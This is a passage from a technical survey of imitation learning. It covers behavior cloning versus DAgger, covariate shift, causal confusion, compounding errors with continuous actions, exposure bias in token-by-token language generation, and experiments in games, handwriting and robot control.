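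This is weak evidence of practical harm. With $T=100$, the best policy fails on one prompt in $10^{30}$ and the learner fails on about fifty in $10^{30}$. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that the misspecification in their construction is exponentially small and leave a stronger example as an open problem.

Interaction alone does not remove the barrier. Rohatgi and colleagues name Forward Training as an interactive method covered by the theorem. Their definition also fits DAgger if it learns a separate policy for each step and returns the policy from a fixed round, since its training data for step $t$ then never depend on what the expert does later. But the theorem does not cover DAgger if it shares parameters across steps or chooses its final policy from among the rounds based on whole runs. It does not cover AggreVaTe either, because the expert's cost-to-go depends on how the expert finishes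 the run. It is not known whether any of these methods can achieve a $C$ that grows more slowly than $T$.

### What efficient algorithms can achieve

Rohatgi and colleagues studied whether a better algorithm could avoid per-step losses and still run fast. They used autoregressive linear models, in which the probability of the next token $a$ after prefix $s$ is proportional to $\exp(\theta\cdot\phi(s,a))$. The features $\phi$ are fixed and training adjusts only the weights $\theta$, much like training only the last layer of a language model. Next-token training is efficient for these models and, with the correction for unlucky data, has a $C$ of order $T$.

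The negative result depends on the difficulty of a problem called learning parity with noise. Each example is a random string of bits plus an extra bit, which shows whether a secret subset of the string contains an odd or even number of ones. Some of these extra bits are flipped at random. Cryptographers widely assume that this problem is hard. The theorem uses a strong version of that assumption, that even detecting such a pattern takes nearly exponential time.

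Rohatgi and colleagues turned the string into a prompt and had the expert write the extra bit $T$ times, flipping it almost half the time. Each token is then so close to random that a linear model with small weights can nearly match its probabilities. Together, the $T$ tokens reveal the secret pattern, and a fast learner with a small $C$ would have to find it. So under the assumption, no efficient algorithm can keep $C$ constant, or even limit its growth to a power of $\log T$.

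A factor such as $\sqrt T$ remains possible. For a vocabulary of two tokens, Rohatgi and colleagues give an algorithm that learns the sequence in blocks of $K$ tokens and reduces $C$ to order $T/K$. It is efficient for any fixed $K$, but computing time rises steeply with $K$. The hardness result does not apply when the learner can see the expert's probabilities, so it is still unknown whether a small model could copy a large one more efficiently in that case.

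### Misleading cues

The learner at the stop sign lacked the history it needed, but at a traffic light the history can mislead it. Suppose that in each run of 100 steps the expert brakes for 50 steps at a red light and drives for 50 after it turns green. The learner can choose between two policies. One repeats the previous action, starting from a correct first action. The other reads the light from a blurred image and is wrong in 2% of steps.

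In the recordings, repeating the previous action is wrong only when the light changes, which happens at 1% of steps. Behavior cloning therefore chooses this policy. When the policy drives, it brakes at the first step and keeps braking, so it is wrong 50% of the time. Like Kääriäinen's sequence labeller, it copies its own last output.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) identified this kind of failure as a basic problem of imitation learning and called it causal misidentification. In its setting, the learner can observe everything the expert used but does not know which inputs caused the expert's actions, as the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) explains. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studies the special case in which the misleading cue is the previous action, and describes it as widespread.

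A cue that is always right in the recordings does no harm until the environment changes. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot that learns to pick up a cup that always stands next to a bowl during training. The robot may locate the cup by looking at the bowl, which works until someone else moves the bowl. The previous action at the traffic light is a more dangerous cue because it is right only 99% of the time, and the learner's own first mistake is enough to make it useless.

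Many proposed remedies add information that plain recordings lack. De Haan and colleagues trained policies for many possible sets of causes at once, then acted in the environment to find the right set, but they tested this only in fairly simple synthetic settings. The method in *Fighting Copycat Agents* uses only recordings, but it requires knowing in advance that the previous action is the misleading cue. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) varies the starting state to find confusing inputs and hides them from the learner. It needs no further answers from the expert, though its experiments cover only CartPole and Reacher, two standard control tasks. *GABRIL* (2025) directs the learner's attention using records of where a person was looking. OREO, an earlier method, needs only the recordings. It identifies the objects in each image and hides some at random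 during training. *GABRIL* reports that adding gaze records improves OREO.

### Three regimes of covariate shift

In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) trace these failures to feedback, in which a policy's actions affect its later inputs. This feedback causes covariate shift, a change in the distribution of inputs. They distinguish three regimes by whether the policy class contains the expert's policy and whether the recordings cover the states the learner reaches.

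| Regime | Does the class contain the expert's policy? | Do the recordings cover the learner's states? | What the learner needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not necessarily | More demonstrations |
| "Goldilocks" | No | Yes | Its own runs, but no new expert labels |
| Hard | No | No | An interactive expert |

In the middle regime, the ratio $d_\pi(s)/d_{\pi^*}(s)$, which compares how often the learner and the expert visit state $s$, has an upper limit. The learner can estimate this ratio by running its policy in a simulator, then weight each recorded example by it. The weighted examples show how the policy performs on the states it visits, without new labels from the expert.

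The traffic light example belongs to the middle regime. A green light after a braking action occurs in 1% of the recorded steps, when the expert is about to start driving. The policy that repeats its last action spends 50% of its steps in that state, so the ratio is 50. Weighting those steps by 50 raises this policy's error from 1% to 50%, while the error of the policy that reads the light stays at 2%, so training selects the policy that reads the light.

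Reweighting the demonstrations cannot help with states they don't contain, such as the edge of the lane when a careful expert drives. If the learner's policy class contains the expert's policy, enough demonstrations will still keep the learner away from such states. Otherwise, the learner may keep reaching them, and someone has to label them, as in DAgger.

The boundary between the regimes is less clear in practice, because an engineer rarely knows whether a policy class contains the expert's policy. The corrections for the middle regime also require that the learner can recover from a mistake within one step. Spencer and colleagues describe this requirement as often very strong, and they call for new benchmark tasks that are feasible but that behavior cloning does not already solve easily.

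### Why continuous actions can be worse

A learned steering angle almost never equals the expert's exactly, which makes Ross and Bagnell's bound useless even if the learner's class contains the expert's policy. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that more data does not fix this. A learner given $n$ noise-free examples of a function with a slope of at most 1 can get within about $1/n$ of the true value, but its expected 0-1 loss is still 1. Foster and colleagues' bound has the same weakness, because two steering rules that always differ by a thousandth of a degree never produce the same run, so the Hellinger distance between them is as large as possible.

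Simchowitz and colleagues therefore measured the distance between the learner's actions and the expert's, and studied tasks that look easy. The expert is smooth and deterministic. The system is stable, meaning the effect of any disturbance shrinks exponentially, with or without the expert acting. The learner has only recordings of the expert and no model of how the system responds to actions. Its policy must be smooth and depend only on the current state, and any random noise it adds must have the same distribution in every state.

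Under these assumptions, there is a family of tasks in which a learner can bring its error on the expert's states down to some small $\epsilon_n$ with $n$ recordings. Yet for every learning algorithm of this kind, the family contains a task with an expected performance gap of at least a constant times

$$\min\{1.05^T\epsilon_n,\ \text{a limit set by the smoothness of the learner's policy}\}.$$

The factor $1.05^T$ is 132 for 100 steps and about 2.3 million for 300. The result also covers methods that learn from recorded costs, as long as they do not interact with the system.

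A system with two coordinates, $x$ and $y$, shows how this is possible when both the system and the expert are stable. It is the core of the published proof, with numbers filled in. The learner's action adds $p$ to $x$ and $q$ to $y$, and the learner does not know which of two worlds it is in:

$$\text{World 1: } x'=1.5x+0.75y+p,\quad y'=-0.75x+q$$
$$\text{World 2: } x'=-0.875x+0.75y+p,\quad y'=q$$

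Without any action, disturbances die out in both worlds. In the recordings, $x$ is always 0 by the time the learner's choice matters, and the expert's action there is $p=-0.75y$ in both worlds. A smooth policy that copies this must have the form $p\approx kx-0.75y$ near zero, but the recordings don't determine $k$. Substituting this form gives $x'=(1.5+k)x$ in world 1 and $x'=(k-0.875)x$ in world 2.

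For errors in $x$ to shrink, $k$ must lie between $-2.5$ and $-0.5$ in world 1, and between $-0.125$ and $1.875$ in world 2. No value works in both. With the best compromise, $k=-0.3125$, an error grows by 19% at every step, so it is 31 times as large after 20 steps. In world 1, disturbances used to die out because a change in $x$ pushed $y$ the other way, and $y$ then pushed $x$ back. Copying the expert's correct response to $y$ cancels $y$'s push on $x$.

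The full construction also produces the first error in $x$. Half the runs start in a separate region where the expert's action follows a complicated function. The expert would set $x$ to exactly 0 there, but the learner's small error moves it slightly away from 0.

A learner could find out which world it is in by asking an interactive expert for the action in a single state where $x$ is not 0, since that action differs between the worlds. The expert recovers quickly from a disturbance, so recoverability is good in this task. A learner that knew how the system responds to actions could also avoid the problem, by considering only policies that keep the system stable.

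Simchowitz and colleagues proved a worse result for systems that can be unstable when nobody acts. For every method that uses recordings alone, even with policies that have memory or are not smooth, the gap can grow as $2^T\epsilon_n$, up to a constant limit. The theorem applies only if the state has enough dimensions, which for 100 steps means at least 43.

### Remedies that change the policy or the data

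For stable systems, dropping one of the restrictions on the learner's policy can be enough. A simpler example is the system $x'=\pm1.05x+p$, where the sign is fixed but unknown. Any smooth rule that depends only on $x$ lets errors grow for one of the two signs. A policy that alternates between $p=-1.05x$ and $p=1.05x$ brings $x$ to exactly 0 within two steps, because one of the two actions must cancel the $\pm1.05x$ term. A policy with memory can determine the sign from the previous step. Choosing between the two actions at random also works in most runs, but $x$ becomes very large in the few runs where the choice is repeatedly wrong.

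Many robot-learning systems already use less simple policies. A diffusion policy starts from random numbers and refines them into an action, so its randomness can differ from state to state. With action chunking, a policy chooses several actions at once and carries them out without checking the state in between. Simchowitz and colleagues tested both on the system from their main proof. As a plain behavior-cloning policy trained, its error on held-out recordings fell, but its own runs got worse. Diffusion policies did better, and chunks of four or eight actions improved them further. Within a chunk, the learner does not react to its own errors, so the system's natural stability can damp them.

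These experiments support the explanation but provide little evidence about real robots. Random actions did better than every learned policy on this test, because the system is stable if left alone. Simchowitz and colleagues call their evidence for the more complex policies preliminary.

Better recordings can help even a simple policy. If the expert keeps the system stable and the states it visits are spread smoothly in every direction, behavior cloning with a smooth policy has a gap that grows only linearly with $T$ for a given small error on the recordings. In the two-world example, such recordings would include states with $x$ slightly above or below 0, so the learner could identify the right $k$. Adding noise to the expert's actions can produce this spread if the actions can move the system in every direction. Pomerleau's shifted camera images served a similar purpose, but with added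 noise the expert supplies the labels as it corrects the disturbances.

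## Token sequences: which assumptions carry over

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a decoding rule picks one to append. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, treat this as a control problem, with the language model as the policy $\pi$ and the source of the training text as the expert $\pi^*$. The state $s_t$ is the prefix, meaning the prompt $x$ and the tokens $y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}$ written so far. The action $a_t$ is the next token, $y_t$.

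Where a car ends up after a steering command depends on the tyres, the slope and the wind. A token leads to exactly one next state, the old prefix with the new token on the end:

$$s_{t+1}=(x,y_1,\dots,y_t).$$

In the notation of *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), the transition distribution assigns probability 1 to this state. A run ends when the model writes an end-of-sequence token. In *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026), that token leads to a state the process never leaves, and the entire reward is assigned to the last step because it depends on the finished answer. If the reward lies between 0 and 1, the total cost of a run has range $R=1$, regardless of the answer's length.

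### Teacher forcing as behavior cloning

Teacher forcing trains the model to predict each token of a document from the correct tokens before it. Its expected loss is

$$L(\pi)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb E_{s\sim d^t_{\pi^*}}\,\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)}\big[-\log\pi(a\mid s)\big].$$

The states come from the expert's distribution, as in behavior cloning, because human authors wrote every prefix. Arora and colleagues make the match exact by subtracting the loss that the expert itself would have in the same state:

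$$\ell(s,\pi)=\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)}\left[\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}\right].$$

This quantity, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is 0 when the two policies give every token the same probability. The subtracted term does not depend on $\pi$, so the same model minimises both losses. When the model generates text, its prefixes come from $d_\pi$ instead. Researchers in language generation call this mismatch exposure bias.

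Arora and colleagues then use Ross and Bagnell's theorem to conclude that the model's excess loss on its own prefixes lies between $T\epsilon$ and $T^2\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the average divergence on human-written prefixes. But the theorem requires a loss at least as large as the probability of disagreement and a cost of at most 1 per step, and the divergence guarantees neither. If people write "yes" and "no" equally often at some point and the model gives them 51% and 49%, the probabilities differ by 0.01 while the divergence is only 0.0002. On an unusual prefix, the divergence can be far above 1. The quadratic bound is therefore suggestive for text, but not proven.

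The guarantee that Foster and colleagues proved carries over more cleanly, because it already covers log loss and experts who choose at random. Rohatgi and colleagues state it for text. On any score between 0 and 1, such as coherence or the correctness of a proof, the model's average is at most $D$ below the writers' average, where $D$ is the Hellinger distance between the model's text and theirs. With a million candidate models, $\delta=0.05$ and 1,000 training documents, $D$ is at most 0.18, whatever the length of the documents. The guarantee assumes that the candidates include the writers' policy, which is doubtful for text from the whole internet.

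### DAgger's assumptions one at a time

| What DAgger relies on | Does it hold for text? |
|---|---|
| The learner can visit its own states | Yes, and cheaply |
| An expert can label any state | Not if the expert is the authors of a corpus |
| Disagreeing with the expert is a mistake | Often not, since many next tokens are acceptable |
| The expert recovers quickly from a mistake (small $u$) | Only if a written correction counts as recovery |
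| The policy that training produces is the one that acts | Only if training takes the decoding rule into account |
| One policy in the class fits all the labels | Unknown, and doubtful for small models |

Text is easier than driving in one respect, because a program can copy a prefix, try a hundred different next tokens from it and discard the results. This makes methods such as SEARN practical. The advantage disappears when tokens have effects outside the text. For example, a model cannot take back an email it has sent, and the reply is not a deterministic function of the prefix.

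Memory is also less of a problem. Rohatgi and colleagues call the process accretive, meaning that each state contains all the earlier states and actions. A learner that reads the whole prefix therefore avoids the problem at the stop sign. But an author may know things the prefix does not contain. When a reporter copies a casualty figure from her notes, the model's input is only the text before it. The best the model can learn from such examples is to write a plausible number. Asking the reporter to label more prefixes would not help unless she also shared her notes.

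### Recovery means writing a correction

After a car drifts, it can steer back to the middle of the lane, where the drift no longer matters, but a token stays in the prefix once the model has written it. If the model writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney", no further tokens can turn the prefix into one that a careful author would have produced. The model can only add a correction such as "No, that is wrong, it is Canberra."

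Whether this counts as recovery depends on how the task measures cost. If a grader checks only the last line of a solution, a wrong intermediate result that the model later corrects adds no cost, so $u$ can be small. But an encyclopedia article that must contain no false sentence has failed as soon as the sentence about Sydney is complete, and nothing written afterwards can lower the cost. The same applies to a data file in which one stray token makes the format invalid. So recoverability in text depends on what the reader or grader will accept, whereas in a control task it comes largely from physics.

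### Many acceptable tokens

Two competent authors continuing the same sentence will usually choose different words. As with Syed and Schapire's coin-tossing expert, 0-1 loss then penalises even a learner that matches the expert's probabilities exactly. If the expert is equally likely to choose any of four words, that learner's expected loss is 0.75. 0-1 loss also penalises a harmless synonym as much as a wrong minus sign that can ruin the answer to a calculation.

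Comparing probabilities avoids this problem, but a corpus does not contain its writers' probabilities. Most long prefixes occur only once, so the corpus records one next token and gives no direct evidence of what else the writer might have written. Another option is to judge whole outputs. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) counts an output as acceptable if it is within a set distance of a reference text. This allows small variations but may reject an equally good answer with a different structure. A grader that runs a program or checks a proof accepts any correct version, but it only scores the output and does not supply the expert action that DAgger requires.

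### The authors cannot be asked

Arora and colleagues remark that access to an expert is often unrealistic. Such access is impossible for a corpus, because its writers produced their texts before the model existed and most will never see the model's output. *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* quotes a commenter, Razied, who says that a DAgger dataset for language would require people to take all existing physics books, insert passages written by a model, and then write the corrections that should follow. Razied doubts that such a dataset will ever exist, since it would have to be many times larger than the internet.

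That estimate assumes that each kind of mistake needs its own examples. In Li and Zhang's cliff example, a single rule, how to leave the rest area, limited the harm of many different mistakes. If "check the last result and correct it if it is wrong" is a rule of this kind, a modest number of corrections could also limit the harm of many kinds of mistakes, but nothing in the theory shows that it is such a rule. A larger model can also label any prefix in the authors' place, which is the idea behind on-policy distillation.

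Either kind of expert needs to be told whether to give what would probably come next in the text or what should come next. A document that has just stated a falsehood will often build on it, so an accurate predictor of human text will do so too. An expert who gives the probable continuation may therefore never return to the truth, and copying that expert perfectly would not help the learner recover. DAgger's guarantee still holds in this case, but it is of little use because it only compares the learner with the expert.

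Ordinary text does contain some corrections. A comment on *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* points out that people online often make a small grammatical slip and then carry on correctly, so a model can learn to do the same. On this view, models should have more trouble with scientific papers than with unedited forum posts, because scientists remove their false starts before publication. Pomerleau had the same problem with good drivers, since careful editing and good driving both leave fewer examples of how to recover from an error.

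### The decoding rule changes the policy

A decoding rule chooses tokens using the probabilities the model learned in training. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, sometimes after sharpening them or removing the least likely tokens. Beam search keeps several partial texts and looks for one with a high total probability. Arora and colleagues therefore treat the distribution of prefixes as depending on both the model and the decoding rule.

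A model that has learned the expert's probabilities exactly can still fail under greedy decoding. Suppose authors end a list after each item with probability 0.1 and otherwise add another item. If the model samples, its lists will average 10 items. If it decodes greedily, it will never end a list, because adding an item is always more probable. The model's loss on the authors' prefixes is as low as it can be, and it has no error in the sense of the behavior cloning theorems, but those theorems concern a policy that samples from the model.

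Decoding can also prevent mistakes. If each token that would derail an answer has a very low probability, a rule that drops unlikely tokens will remove many of them. In DAgger, the learner should therefore collect its prefixes with the decoding rule it will use in deployment. Corrections gathered from sampled text may cover few of the states that greedy decoding reaches.

### An illustration: leaving the track and returning

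This invented example shows how much recovery can matter. An answer has 1,000 tokens. At each token, a learner that is on the right track leaves it with probability 0.001. The expert never leaves the track but, if placed off it, returns with probability 0.1 per token. Each token written off the track adds 1 to the loss, and the tokens after a return add nothing.

A cloned learner has never seen an off-track prefix. Suppose that it does not return at all. The chance that it is still on track after $t$ tokens is $0.999^t$, so the expected number of tokens off track is

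$$\sum_{t=1}^{1000}\big(1-0.999^t\big)\approx 368 .$$

A second learner leaves just as often but has learned from the expert's corrections to return with probability 0.1 at each token. Its excursions last 10 tokens on average, and each answer contains about one. The formula for recovery in the labelling example, with $r=0.1$, gives a total of 9.8.

| | Tokens off track | Answers on track at the last token |
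|---|---|---|
| Learner that never returns | 368 | 37% |
| Learner that returns as the expert does | 9.8 | 99% |
| Either learner, if even the expert cannot return | 368 | 37% |

The second learner's result matches the $uTe$ theorem. One wrong token adds 10 to the total loss if the expert takes over afterwards, so $u=10$. Measured as a difference in probabilities, this learner's disagreement with the expert is 0.001 on the track and zero off it, so the bound is $10\times1000\times0.001=10$. The cloned learner has the same error on the expert's prefixes, but it also differs from the expert by 0.1 at every off-track prefix, where the expert might return and the learner does not. This raises its average disagreement to 0.037 and the bound to 374, close to its actual loss of 368.

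In the last row, asking the expert to label off-track prefixes is useless because its labels never lead back to the track. The only thing that would help is making the learner less likely to leave the track. This row includes the encyclopedia article containing a false sentence, and any other text where the expert would simply continue from the error.

### Does accuracy have to decay exponentially?

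Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University who was then also at Meta, turned the possibility of leaving the track into a general argument against language models of this type. On a slide for a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, drew a tree of all possible token sequences with a smaller tree of correct answers inside it. If each token has probability $e$ of leaving the smaller tree, then

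$$P(\text{correct})=(1-e)^T .$$

This $e$ is the chance of leaving the track, whereas the $e$ in $uTe$ also counts disagreements off the track. LeCun concluded that the problem cannot be fixed "without a major redesign". Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that the chance of a correct answer halves about every 70 tokens if $e$ is 1%, and about every 700 if it is 0.1%.

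The formula describes the first learner in the illustration, which stays on track for the whole answer in $0.999^{1000}\approx37\%$ of runs. (The 368 tokens off track are a different quantity, and the digits agree only because $T=1/e$ here.) The same process can thus make the share of flawless answers decay exponentially and the number of bad tokens grow almost quadratically.

The same arithmetic also has an optimistic reading. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve it for the longest task that a model completes with probability $s$ when each step succeeds with probability $p$:

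$$T_s\approx\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

At $s=0.5$, raising $p$ from 99% to 99.9% increases the feasible task length about tenfold, from about 69 steps to 693, even though the improvement looks slight on a short test.

Miranda lists three assumptions behind the formula: errors are independent, $e$ is the same at every position, and the model never recovers. LeCun has acknowledged the first. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes a version of his slide that includes independent errors as a condition, and he called independence "a very strong assumption" in an interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

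Independence matters less than it seems. Let $e_t$ be the chance of leaving the correct tree at token $t$, given that the text has stayed inside it until then. The rules of probability alone give

$$P(\text{correct})=(1-e_1)(1-e_2)\cdots(1-e_T),$$

however the errors depend on each other. This product shrinks exponentially if $e_t$ stays above some fixed positive number. If $e_t$ falls quickly enough that the sum of all the $e_t$ remains finite, the product levels off above zero. The argument therefore turns on whether $e_t$ stays up as texts get longer, and on what it means to leave the tree.

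If leaving the tree means making any mistake, $e$ is easy to estimate, but the formula is too pessimistic because a later correction can still lead to a right answer. If it means writing a token after which no continuation would be correct, recovery is impossible by definition and the formula is exact. Wrong intermediate results that the model can still correct then don't count towards $e$, so $e$ could be far smaller than the rate of visible mistakes. LeCun's slide gives no estimate of this $e$.

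The most direct reply to LeCun is that models can correct their errors. A model that reasons in writing before it answers sometimes reaches a wrong result and then revises it. A commenter on *Contra LeCun*, identified as the writer Gwern in *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025), took this as proof that the probability of error need not rise with every token. Razied agreed about factual errors but replied that the model's text still drifts away from human text. As the length grows, a typical model text becomes exponentially less probable under the distribution of human writing than a typical human text of the same length.

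That can be true even if the text is not bad. A difference averaging 0.01 per token on the log scale amounts to a factor of about 22,000 after 1,000 tokens, and two good authors with slightly different habits could differ by as much. The difference can also have the opposite sign, because a model that keeps repeating a common phrase may produce text that is more predictable than human writing but much worse. Razied's better point is that nobody has shown the model what to do on unfamiliar prefixes, so what it does there depends on how well it generalises. Later in the discussion, he said he was less convinced that language models are doomed.

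Arbuzov and colleagues attack the constant $e$. They argue that only 5% to 10% of tokens, which they call key tokens, depend on distant context, and that the error rate on the others approaches zero as context builds up. With $k$ key tokens, their model is

$$P(\text{correct})\approx(1-e_{\text{key}})^k(1-e_{\text{non}})^{T-k}.$$

If 90 of 1,000 tokens are key tokens with a 1% error rate and the rest are always right, the chance of a correct text is 40%, compared with 0.004% if every token had a 1% error rate. If the share of key tokens stays at 9%, the chance falls to about 0.01% at 10,000 tokens, so the decay is slower but still exponential. It stops being exponential only if $k$, the number of key tokens, grows more slowly than the length of the text. Arbuzov and colleagues offer that as a hypothesis, but their main evidence is a share of key tokens, which does not show how $k$ grows with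 length. They also acknowledge that nobody has measured $k$ and the two error rates together on one benchmark. A varying error rate $e$ can also lower the chance of a correct text further. Sinha and colleagues found that models without a separate reasoning phase made more mistakes when their context already contained some.

The theory of behavior cloning gives another reason to doubt a constant $e$. Foster and colleagues' bound does not grow with length, so under its conditions the error per token must fall roughly in proportion to document length when the number of training documents stays the same. The bound does not cover a model that writes texts longer than those it trained on. If the model class is too weak, losses that add up over tokens can again do more harm on longer texts. Writing one token at a time does not itself cause this, because, as Rohatgi and colleagues note, any distribution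 over texts is a product of next-token probabilities, including one that produces only correct answers. A real model may still be unable to learn or compute such a distribution.

A program outside the model can also remove tokens the model has generated. Miranda considers a verifier, such as the Lean proof checker, that rejects an invalid step so that the model can try again. Suppose a proof has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time. Without a checker, it completes 12% of proofs. With up to three independent attempts at each step, it completes 98%, provided that a valid step never leads to a dead end. Removing rejected tokens from the prefix makes text generation partly reversible, but few kinds of writing have a checker as reliable as Lean's.

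When Fridman asked LeCun whether the training data might pull a model back towards the truth, LeCun replied with a different argument. He said developers can fine-tune a model on perhaps 80% of the questions people ask, but the remaining prompts are too varied for training ever to cover. As an example, he said that replacing a few words of a question with their equivalents in another language had turned good answers into nonsense. Like the guardrail that ALVINN had never seen, such a prompt is a shift that the model's own outputs didn't cause. It could make even the first token wrong, and it gives no reason for accuracy to fall as the answer gets longer.

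Miranda proposes to settle the question of length by testing whether $(1-e)^T$ or a two-state model with a chance of recovery, like the one in the illustration, better fits the success rates of real systems at different lengths. He has reported no results.

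## Experiments with driving, games, handwriting and robots

In games and robotics, failures such as a kart falling off the track or a drone hitting a tree are easy to count. In 2011, Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games and a handwriting task, and compared it with behavior cloning and with its predecessors SMILe and SEARN.

### The 2011 tests

The first game was Super Tux Kart, in which the learner steers a kart that moves at a fixed speed. The track floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point, and the game then puts it back in the centre of the track. The software shrank each frame to 25 by 19 pixels, and a linear function of the pixel colours set the steering five times a second. Ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, fitted this function to a human expert's joystick positions. Each of the 20 rounds added one lap of training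 data, or about 1,000 labelled frames.

Behavior cloning did not improve with more laps, because the expert's laps were nearly all alike. SMILe still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds, partly because it mixes policies at random. DAgger, which let the expert drive only in the first round, almost never fell after 5 rounds and never after 15. By then it had used about 15,000 labels, or 50 minutes of driving at five labels a second.

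In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the exact consequences of each action. The learner received only a grid of 22 by 22 cells around Mario for each of the last four images, plus Mario's condition and his last six actions. It used linear classifiers, one for each of four buttons, to choose which to press. Each round added 5,000 labelled frames, enough for about 33 complete stages. The score was the distance Mario covered before he died, ran out of time or finished the stage. An average stage was about 4,200 to 4,300 units long.

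The cloned Mario often got stuck against an obstacle. The planner always jumped well before reaching one, so its recordings never showed how to get over an obstacle from right beside it. More recordings did not help. DAgger reached these positions in its own runs and learned to get out of them. It covered 2,980 units on average when the planner acted only in the first round, and 3,030 when the planner's share of the actions halved each round. SMILe and SEARN did worse.

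Ross and colleagues suggest that occasional expert actions helped by freeing Mario when he got stuck in early rounds, which would otherwise have produced thousands of nearly identical frames of him standing still. But the difference is only 50 units, and halving was the best of nine schedules they tried, so the gain may be due to chance. When the expert's share fell by only a tenth each round, learning was much slower and the score was still rising after 20 rounds.

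The handwriting task used about 6,600 words with 52,000 characters. The learner read each word from left to right and predicted each letter from the image of the current character and the letter it had just predicted. Ross and colleagues trained on nine tenths of the words and tested on the rest, repeating this until they had tested on every tenth.

| Training method | Characters correct |
|---|---|
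| Each character on its own, without context | 82% |
| Previous letter always correct in training (teacher forcing) | 83.6% |
| DAgger | 85.5% |

DAgger removed about 12% of the errors that remained after teacher forcing. There was little room for a larger gain, because a wrong letter affects only the 26 inputs that encode the previous letter. The other 128 inputs are the pixels of the next character, which the mistake doesn't change, so the learner can usually recover at once. The words also average only eight characters. Knowing the previous letter raised accuracy by 1.6 percentage points with teacher forcing and 3.5 with DAgger, so training the learner with its own predictions as inputs more than doubled this gain. SEARN did about as well as DAgger on this task.

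### Cloning on longer runs

Foster and colleagues tested whether behavior cloning gets worse as the task gets longer. In each task the expert was a trained neural network. They took a second network with the same architecture and random initial weights, and trained it on the expert's recorded runs with log loss. They rescaled the rewards so the expert would earn about the same total on runs of any length.

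The task in Walker2d is to make a simulated stick figure walk by controlling its joints. BeamRider is an Atari shooting game with nine possible actions. As the horizon rose from 50 steps to 500, the performance gap stayed about the same in Walker2d and shrank slightly in BeamRider. Because of the rescaling, a constant gap means that the loss on the original scale grows in proportion to $T$, as the bound for shared parameters allows. Foster and colleagues suspect that BeamRider improved because a longer run contains more examples.

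The theorem fits BeamRider better than Walker2d, where continuous actions make its bound too loose to be useful. The good result in Walker2d must have another cause, such as the walker's ability to tolerate small errors.

The third task was to complete a string of three kinds of brackets by closing every open bracket in the right order. The expert was a small transformer trained separately for each length, and a run scored 1 if the whole string was valid and 0 otherwise. Here the gap did grow with length when the number of recordings was fixed.

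Foster and colleagues attribute this growth to the difficulty of the task, because longer strings require a more complex expert and therefore a larger policy class. As a rough measure of complexity, they multiplied the norms of the expert's weight matrices and took the logarithm. This measure rose clearly with length in the bracket task. In a fourth task, steering a car between obstacles, both the measure and the gap rose only a little. These results support the explanation, but the measure is indirect and they computed it for only two tasks.

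### Why the results may differ

Differences between the learners may explain why cloning failed in 2011 but held up in most of these newer tests. The guarantees for cloning require the policy class to contain the expert's policy, and in both 2011 games it probably did not. A linear function of a few hundred pixels can hardly reproduce a human's steering exactly, and no function of what the Mario learner saw could always match a planner that read the game's internal state. DAgger's success shows that the linear class contained a policy good enough to stay on the track. Foster and colleagues, by contrast, chose their architecture so that the learner could represent the expert.

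This is an interpretation, since the two sets of experiments also differ in their tasks, experts and amounts of data. *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) provides more direct evidence, because it changed the learner and kept the task the same. The experiments used 100 random grid worlds in which a robot had to reach a goal and avoid penalty squares, and 16% of its moves went astray. The expert was a program that computed the optimal move. With linear classifiers, DAgger beat cloning, but neither matched the expert. With decision trees up to 100 levels deep, both methods reached the expert's performance at the same rate. DAgger had no clear advantage with these trees even when each label had a 30% chance of being random.

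Using the expert's architecture does not help the learner much if data are scarce. In *DART*, Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017) gave their learners the same network architecture as the expert in four simulated walking and running tasks, but only 50 state-action pairs from each recorded run. Cloning did worse than DAgger in two of the tasks, Walker and Humanoid. The bound based on the number of whole runs does not apply here, because the learner saw only part of each run.

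### Noise from training itself

A learned policy can be unreliable even with plenty of data and a suitable architecture. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) trained learners on 1,000 recorded runs of 1,000 steps in Walker2d and similar tasks. The environment and the expert were deterministic, and the learner's model class could represent the expert. During training, the cloning loss on held-out data fell smoothly, but the reward from complete runs fluctuated widely, sometimes between one update and the next.

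The swings in performance came from the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each update from a small batch of examples, so successive versions of the network differ slightly at random. In Walker2d, tiny changes in the weights could decide whether the figure kept walking or fell. The swings persisted when every update used fresh recordings, so a shortage of data did not cause them. Larger networks and standard regularisation did not remove them either. Larger batches and a rapidly falling learning rate helped, but they made training slower or required more computation.

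The most effective remedy was to average the weights over time. If $\theta_t$ are the weights after update $t$, the averaged weights are

$$\tilde\theta_{t+1}=(1-\gamma)\,\tilde\theta_t+\gamma\,\theta_{t+1},$$

where $\gamma$ is a small number. The averaged network does the acting, while training continues on the ordinary one. Averaging greatly reduced the swings and did not lower the reward in any of the control experiments.

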